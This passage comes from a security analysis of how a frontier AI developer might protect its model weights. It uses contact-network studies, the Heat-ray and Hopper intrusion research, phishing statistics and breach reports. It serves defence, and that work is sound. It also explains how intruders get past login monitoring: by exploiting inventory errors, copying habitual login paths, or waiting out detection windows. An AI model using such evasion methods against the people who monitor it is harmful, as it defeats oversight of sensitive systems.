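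Counting names also treats everyone on the list as equally important. Suppose a control on one administrator avoids 50 units of harm a year and a control on each of the other 19 people avoids 2, for a total of 88. If five of the 19 lose their importance, the developer keeps 75% of its names and 89% of the benefit. If only the administrator changes jobs, it keeps 95% of its names but 43% of the benefit. The share of the benefit that remains is therefore a better measure, provided the developer has reasonable estimates of harm.

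### What this implies for an AI developer

The recommendations below are inferences from hospitals, universities, conferences and one office building. Nobody has tested them at an AI company.

A developer should use the current list of permissions, because an attacker can't use a permission that no longer exists. Records of past contacts help identify links that no permission list contains, such as whose requests people trust and who hears about unpublished methods. How far back these records should go depends on how long the relationships last.

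| Relationship | Contacts to use | When to review |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent teams and long-term suppliers | Most frequent over 6 to 12 months | Twice a year, and when someone changes role |
| Project teams | Most recent 4 to 8 weeks | Monthly, and when a project starts or ends |
| Short contracts, including outside testers | Those under the current contract | At the start, at each renewal and at the end |

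The periods in the table are rough judgements, and a developer should adjust them once it has measured its own overlap.

A long record can mislead even for a permanent team. Suppose an engineer had 40 relevant contacts a month for nine months and then moved to another job, and a successor has had 40 a month for the three months since. A count over the year gives the engineer 360 contacts and the successor 120, so the person who has left the role ranks higher.

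Giving older contacts less weight fixes this. If a contact's weight halves every month, the successor scores 40 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 70, and the former engineer about 10. The review *COVID-19 and Networks* describes evidence that a network built with fading weights represents the spread of disease better than a plain sum of contacts. But weights that fade this quickly would give a very low score to someone whose help people need once a year, such as the person who restores systems after a disaster. The developer would have to identify such people from their permissions.

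Reviewing the list whenever someone changes role makes sense because shared work creates new contacts. Kossinets and Watts found that two students with no mutual acquaintance were about 140 times as likely to start exchanging emails if they shared a class. Joining a project at a company probably has a similar effect, although its size could be very different. A review on the day of the change also protects people who would otherwise wait months for the next scheduled review.

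Calendar reviews are still necessary because some changes leave no record in the personnel system. An engineer may gradually become the person everyone asks for help without changing job title. A simple calculation gives a starting point for the interval. Let r be the cost of one review, B the harm that an up-to-date list avoids each month, and m the share of that benefit lost for each month the list ages. With reviews every T months, the average monthly cost is roughly r/T for the reviews plus mBT/2 for the lost protection. The total is lowest when:

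T = √(2r / (mB))

If a review costs 2 units, B is 20 and m is 10%, the best interval between reviews is about 1.4 months. If m is only 2%, the best interval is about 3.2 months, so a list that changes a fifth as fast needs reviews a little less than half as often. On these invented numbers, the SL5 Standard's yearly review of positions would be too infrequent even for the slower list, unless the reviews prompted by changes of duty caught most of the changes that mattered.

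### The privacy cost

Recording who talks to whom reveals more than a security team needs, including friendships, job interviews, health appointments and complaints about a manager. Employees who know the company logs their contacts may avoid its confidential reporting channels. A central record of contacts, like a ranking of staff, would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

Génois and colleagues obtained signed consent, notified the French privacy regulator and stored only each participant's department. The system detects a contact only when both people wear badges, so 69% participation covered only about 47% of all possible pairs. That may be enough for studying how a disease spreads, but a security programme also needs names, which rules out anonymity, and a dishonest employee can refuse to take part. If the company makes participation compulsory, employees can no longer give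 meaningful consent.

More data doesn't necessarily give a more accurate picture of people's relationships. In *Methods for Inferring Health-Related Social Networks among Coworkers from Online Communication Patterns*, the typical employee named four contacts, while three methods of inferring contacts from email records gave medians of 8, 9 and 14. The extra contacts could still matter to an attacker, since people may open a file from a colleague they didn't name. But a security team that wants to know whom employees trust might learn more from a short survey than from a year of email logs.

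Less intrusive data can supply much of what a developer needs. Its permission lists, project assignments and supplier contracts show many important links without the need to record conversations. Total contacts between teams would show which teams work closely together, and in the French office this pattern was much steadier from day to day than the contacts of individuals.

Where the developer needs data on individuals, it can avoid keeping a full history of their contacts. To give older contacts less weight, it needs only one score for each pair of people, which it halves every month and increases by one at each new contact. It can then delete the times of the contacts. This would remove evidence that might help investigators after a theft, so the developer would still need to keep access logs for its most sensitive systems. Those logs intrude less on private life because they record what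 people do with the model weights or code, not whom they meet.

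## Login data, phishing data and staff trials in ordinary companies

Many organisations record who logs in to which machine, which emails their filters block and how intruders got in. Researchers have used such records to measure how far an attacker can get with one stolen account, who receives attack emails and how often breaches involve suppliers. None of these studies examines the staff of a frontier AI developer, because even the email data Google supplied cover the public's Gmail accounts.

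### How far a stolen account can reach

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied the threat of what they call an identity snowball attack at an unnamed organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. In this attack, an attacker takes over one machine, uses the permissions of whoever is logged in there to take over others, and then repeats the process from those machines.

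They built an access graph from 8.5 days of login records in March 2007, combined with lists of group memberships and administrator rights. The graph covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, and had about 4.5 million arrows. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those in use and calculated which others an attacker could reach from each. From 981 of them, the attacker could take over more than 1,000 other machines.

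Such an attack could also be far too fast for a monthly review of permissions to stop. An attacker who started from a typical machine could take over more than 700 others within a day, even if they could use each person's login only at the moment it happened.

Dunagan and colleagues wrote a program, also called Heat-ray, that looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces. It estimates the benefit of removing an arrow by counting the shortest routes that cross it, which is betweenness applied to permissions instead of people. An administrator reviews the proposed removals and rejects those that would stop someone doing their job. The program learns from these decisions and proposes new removals.

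The first round produced 78 acceptable changes, which cut the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453 per 1,000. Dunagan and colleagues credit most of that fall to just nine of the changes, which removed administrator rights from very large groups, some with thousands of members. Later rounds mostly stopped powerful accounts from logging in to machines where an intruder might steal their permissions. After ten rounds, the number of dangerous starting machines had fallen by 96%, to 41 per 1,000.

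In less than three hours, the program made 9,000 proposals and the researchers judged 1,745 of them acceptable. Carrying out the changes would take longer, because somebody has to check with the people affected.

Dunagan and colleagues also tried simpler rules that looked at each group or account by itself. One rule removed administrator rights from groups that had many members and rights on many machines. Another restricted an account to a single machine if it logged in to many machines and had rights on many.

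| Changes made | Dangerous starting machines per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Rule for accounts | About 780 |
| Rule for groups | About 500 |
| Both rules | About 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

The rule for groups removed the rights of 167 groups, slightly more than Heat-ray did, but left far more of the risk in place. This is the best evidence from a real organisation that network position matters in addition to breadth of access. Removing rights only from the biggest groups would help a developer a lot, but would miss some of the permissions that connect otherwise separate parts of the network.

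The 96% figure comes from a calculation on the graph, and nobody measured whether real attacks became rarer or smaller. Dunagan and colleagues also used the same 8.5 days of data to choose the changes and to calculate their effect. Permissions build up again as people change jobs, so the benefit would shrink unless the organisation repeated the exercise.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker starts from one random machine. If an attacker took over 20 random machines, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be:

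1 − 0.959^20 ≈ 57%

An attacker who could choose where to start would pick one of the remaining dangerous machines. Heat-ray also treats the loss of any machine as equally serious, so an AI developer would still have to check whether any of the remaining routes leads to the model weights.

### Detecting an intruder who changes accounts

Removing permissions can't close every route, because administrators have to log in somewhere. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) therefore tries to detect intruders as they move between machines at Dropbox, a file-storage company. The data covered 784 million successful logins between internal machines over 15 months. Removing print jobs, routine automated logins and similar events left about 3.5 million, from a network of 634 accounts and 2,327 machines.

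Many detection systems raise an alarm whenever someone makes an unusual login. This causes too many false alarms because honest staff often make unusual logins too. At Dropbox, tens of thousands of logins involved a rare combination of an account and two machines.

Hopper, the system that Ho and colleagues built, links logins into paths and looks for those where a person switches to an account that isn't theirs and ends up on a machine their own account couldn't open. The logs don't always show who was behind a login, for example when several administrators have recently used the same server. In those cases, Hopper scores how rare the path is compared with the previous 30 days and raises an alarm only for the most suspicious paths.

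Dropbox had no known real attacks of this kind, so Ho and colleagues added 326 simulated ones to the records. The test also included one exercise in which the company's own security specialists started from a volunteer's laptop, stole an administrator's credentials and reached a server that manages everyone's accounts. Hopper detected that exercise and 308 of the simulations, 94.5% of the total. It raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. An earlier system would have raised almost eight times as many to catch the same number of attacks.

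Nine alarms a day is manageable. If each took 20 minutes to check, an invented figure, they would take three hours of an analyst's day. However, if the company suffered one real intrusion a year, only about one alarm in 3,300 would be true, and an analyst who has dismissed thousands may well dismiss that one too. A developer could use its ranking to have staff look first at alarms that involve the most sensitive machines. Ho and colleagues suggest giving login paths that involve such machines a higher score, but they didn't test this.

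Errors in the company's inventory records, such as a laptop listed under the wrong owner, caused nine of Hopper's 18 misses. With accurate records, Hopper would have caught all nine. The other nine attacks followed routes that legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days. An intruder who has studied a company's habits is therefore harder to catch, though Hopper still detected 38 of the 41 attacks that used both of the researchers' methods of hiding.

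The simulations also suggest that an attacker's starting point may matter little. Ho and colleagues picked 50 employees at random at a company that works hard to limit access, and found a route to a high-value server from the machines of 40 of them. For 13 employees, the whole route used connections that legitimate users had made before. If most employees' machines can serve as a starting point, extra protection for a few of them won't keep a persistent attacker out. The shared servers where administrators leave usable credentials probably deserve attention first.

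Access at Dropbox was also very uneven. More than 90% of machines received logins from at most ten others and logged in to at most ten, while a few administrators' machines and monitoring servers connected to over 100. Targeting the best-connected machines works well in such a network, as the epidemic models predict. In the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied, most accounts likewise held administrator rights on only a few machines, while a few accounts held them on very many.

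Hopper can't detect insiders who misuse their own permissions, because they never switch accounts. It would not have flagged Linwei Ding, who copied documents at Google that his own account could open. It would also miss a custodian who used their own access to export the weights. Ho and colleagues also count an attack as detected if any of its logins triggers an alarm, even the last one, by which time a thief may already be copying files.

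### Who receives attack emails

Login graphs describe what happens after an attacker gets in. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) examines who is likely to be attacked. It analyses 1.2 billion malicious emails sent to Gmail's consumer users between April and August 2020, which either linked to phishing sites or carried harmful attachments. On average, 17 million users received at least one such email each week.

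Simoiu and colleagues compared these users with users who had received no attacks. For each characteristic, they estimated an odds ratio, holding the other characteristics constant. The odds are the chance of receiving an attack divided by the chance of not receiving one. If 1% of users whose details had never leaked received an attack in a given week, an odds ratio of 5.2 would mean that about 5% of otherwise similar users with leaked details received one.

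| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Details exposed in a data breach | Not exposed | 5.20 |
| High Gmail activity | Inactive | 5.18 |
| Account recovery option set up | None | 2.34 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | Aged 18 to 24 | 1.64 |
| Two-factor login | Password only | 1.34 |
| Uses only a mobile device | Several types of device | 0.80 |

The result for data breaches supports OpenAI's warning to its customers after the Mixpanel incident, since attackers seem to collect leaked addresses. But people who use many online services are more likely both to have their details leaked and to appear on other lists, so the leak may not explain the whole difference. The estimate also varied widely from week to week and was higher when phishing was more common than harmful attachments.

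Google notes that the people under attack change from week to week, while the overall patterns stay fairly stable. In records of human contacts, individuals also change faster than groups. A developer could therefore give some extra protection to everyone whose work address has leaked, but a list of last week's most attacked people would soon be out of date.

These figures are weak evidence of who is worth attacking. Most of the attacks were brief and took little effort. The typical campaign of harmful attachments lasted one day, and 91% of phishing campaigns sent fewer than 1,000 emails. Attackers of this kind send emails to whatever addresses they have. Simoiu and colleagues had no information about people's jobs or what their accounts could access, so the data help estimate p0, the chance of misuse, but not H, the possible harm.

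Even for p0, the number of attacks is a poor guide, because some attacks are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose a recruiter receives 500 mass emails a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, while a custodian of the weights receives one carefully prepared message with a one in ten chance. The custodian is about twice as likely as the recruiter to be compromised that year.

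| Access holder | Attacks a year | Chance that each succeeds | Yearly chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 500 | 0.01% | 4.9% |
| Custodian | 1 | 10% | 10% |

A developer that ranked staff by the number of blocked emails would put the recruiter far above the custodian, although an attacker is twice as likely to get in through the custodian. The count might also leave out the carefully prepared message, because a message written for one person is harder to recognise as malicious. Simoiu and colleagues, for example, could include only emails that Gmail's automated systems recognised as malicious.

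Targeted attacks follow a different pattern. Virus Bulletin's *Research paper profiles victims of targeted attacks* (2015) describes a study by four current or former employees of the security company Symantec, who used methods from epidemiology to find what raises the risk of such an attack. Organisations working in national security and international affairs faced the highest risk, which suggests that attackers who choose their victims look for valuable information. Frontier AI developers now hold information of great interest to governments, so their risk is probably closer to a security agency's than to the average Gmail user's.

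### Breaches that involve third parties

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), by the US telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, in which someone unauthorised is confirmed to have obtained data. Third parties were involved in 48% of these breaches. The figure was 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

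According to TechTarget, the definition includes both attacks through a vendor's software that the victim uses, for example through a flaw in the product, and attacks on a vendor that stores the victim's data in its own systems. The malicious code in LiteLLM and the theft of OpenAI's customer list from Mixpanel would therefore both count, although they call for different controls. A company can limit what software can open on the company's machines, but it can do much less once a supplier holds a copy of its data.

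The third-party share of breaches rose from 30% to 48%, but that could happen without suppliers becoming less safe. For example, if 30 out of 100 breaches involve third parties and the other 70 fall to about 32, the share becomes 48%. Part of the actual rise probably reflects more attacks through software flaws, which are now the most common way attackers get in, at 31% of breaches. A flaw in a vendor's product can count as third-party involvement.

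A developer can't use a share of this kind to decide which supplier to check first, because it leaves out suppliers that had no breach. Even a count of breaches for each supplier would mislead, because it ignores how many customers each one has. If a supplier with 10,000 customers causes breaches at 20 of them in a year, and a supplier with 50 customers causes a breach at one, the larger supplier has the higher count but the lower rate (0.2% of customers, compared with 2%).

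| Supplier | Customers | Customers with a breach | Risk for each customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Small | 50 | 1 | 2% |

A customer of the small supplier faces ten times the risk, even though the large supplier appears in the breach records 20 times as often. Losing a mailing list also counts as one breach in the records, the same as losing secret training methods. A developer still has to work out for itself what each supplier holds and can access.

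AI models broke into companies during Irregular's tests, and breach records would also list those companies as the victims. A developer that judged its testers only by its own breaches would therefore see nothing wrong with Irregular.

Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations completely fixed missing or weak multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) on their cloud accounts. Half of these problems were gone within a month, but it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions. Because fixes can take this long, a developer that finds such a problem should reduce what the supplier can reach straight away and restore the access once the supplier has fixed it.

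### Testing controls on staff

In the formula, a control's value depends on p0 − p1, the amount by which the control reduces the chance of misuse. None of the studies above measured this reduction, because none gave a control to some staff and withheld it from similar staff.

Simply comparing protected people with unprotected people can give the wrong answer. In the Gmail data, users with two-factor login had 1.34 times the odds of receiving an attack. People who expect to be attacked are probably more likely to turn it on, and those who do may also use more online services, so the higher odds don't mean that two-factor login attracts attackers. For the same reason, if a developer gave strict controls to its most exposed staff and then compared their record with everyone else's, controls that worked well could look useless or even harmful.

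Random assignment avoids this. A developer that plans to introduce a control for everyone can choose at random which teams get it first, then compare them with the teams still waiting. Every team eventually gets the control, and the rollout often takes no longer than it otherwise would, because the security team couldn't have equipped everyone on the first day.

The difficulty is that serious incidents are rare. For a trial with two equal groups, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each is:

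n ≈ 7.84 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that assigns teams rather than individuals needs more people, because colleagues tend to behave alike. The chances in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Without the control | With the control | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a test email | 20% | 10% | About 200 |
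| Loses control of an account within a year | 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| Misuse of a custodian's access within a year | 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |

A developer with 5,000 staff could easily run the first trial and could just about run the second. It could never run the third, which needs 9,400 people, because it may have only 100 custodians. Even a dozen developers together would have only about 1,200. So a developer has to justify the controls on its most important staff by reasoning and simulated attacks rather than by counting thefts.

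Clicks are easier to count but only loosely related to theft. A physical security key may not change how often people click links to a fake login page, but it can stop an attacker from using a password entered there. A trial that measured only clicks would show no benefit from the key. It would be better to measure whether the testers got into the account.

Verizon found that in phishing simulations, the median click rate was 40% higher for phone-based methods, such as calls and text messages, than for email. The comparison includes only 35 phone-based campaigns, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But a developer that tests its help desk only by email probably underestimates how often a caller could persuade someone to reset a password.

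Exercises like the one at Dropbox are a more realistic test of controls on key staff. Specialists try to reach a valuable target, and the company learns which control stopped them or where none did. One exercise can reveal a serious gap, but it can't show how much safer the company has become. To measure that, a developer would have to run similar exercises before and after introducing a control, ideally with specialists who didn't know which controls were new.

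### Criminals in the data and states at the door

AI developers worry about foreign intelligence services, while most attackers in these records wanted money. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives motives by industry. Some breaches have more than one motive, so an industry's shares can total more than 100%.

| Industry | Financial motive | Espionage | Internal actors |
|---|---|---|---|
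| Finance and insurance | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| Healthcare | 99% | 2% | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 87% | 15% | 5% |
| Education | 78% | 21% | 22% |

The report has no separate category for AI developers. They have designs worth stealing, as manufacturers do, and employ many researchers, as universities do, so the last two rows are probably the better comparison. Relying on bank and hospital data could lead a developer to prepare for the wrong attackers.

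Espionage may also be more common than these shares suggest, because undetected thefts are not counted as confirmed breaches. Nearly half of the recorded breaches involved ransomware, where the attackers usually reveal themselves to demand payment. A spy who copies algorithmic insights has good reason to stay hidden, so the theft may never be detected.

The figures for internal actors need similar care, because they include honest mistakes as well as theft. Misuse of legitimate privileges accounted for only 3% of breaches in the 2026 data. Insiders could still be a significant problem for AI developers, because an employee can remember secrets and take them to a new job without leaving a trace.

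Careless insiders are easier to observe. Verizon also examined records from software that detects when staff send confidential data outside the company. Source code was the type of data staff most often sent to external AI services, and 3.2% of the rule violations involved research or technical documents. At an AI developer, such files could contain algorithmic insights. Blocking uploads to unapproved services would cover every employee, so the developer wouldn't need to predict who will be careless.

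States are also more patient than most criminals. Hopper links two logins only if they happen within 24 hours of each other, the longest a remote session could last at Dropbox. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could leave malicious software on a shared server, wait until that time has passed and then act when a legitimate administrator logs in. A criminal who wants a quick ransom may not bother, but an intelligence service could easily wait a week. An intelligence service is therefore probably less likely to be caught in reality than in the simulations.

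An AI developer's network may also be harder to monitor than Dropbox's, where most staff logged in directly from a laptop to the server they needed. Ho and colleagues warn that false alarms could multiply where many people log in to shared servers and continue from there to other machines. AI researchers who share computing clusters may well work this way. AI agents would make monitoring harder still. Hopper ignores approved automated logins that recur in the same form on at least half of the days in its records, but an agent that chooses its own steps could constantly produce new login paths.

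The detection rates and percentages from these companies therefore don't transfer to an AI developer, but the methods do. The finding that a few permissions create much of the risk probably transfers too, because permissions pile up in any organisation where people change jobs and nobody removes their old access. Dunagan and colleagues published detailed results for only one organisation because the data would help attackers find their way in, and AI developers have at least as much reason to keep their own data private.

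A developer can repeat the analysis internally with the weights server as the target. The developer would count the accounts from which an attacker could reach the weights, remove the permissions that most of the routes share, and count again a month later using new login records. The second count would show whether the improvement had lasted. The 2009 study couldn't show this because it had only 8.5 days of data.
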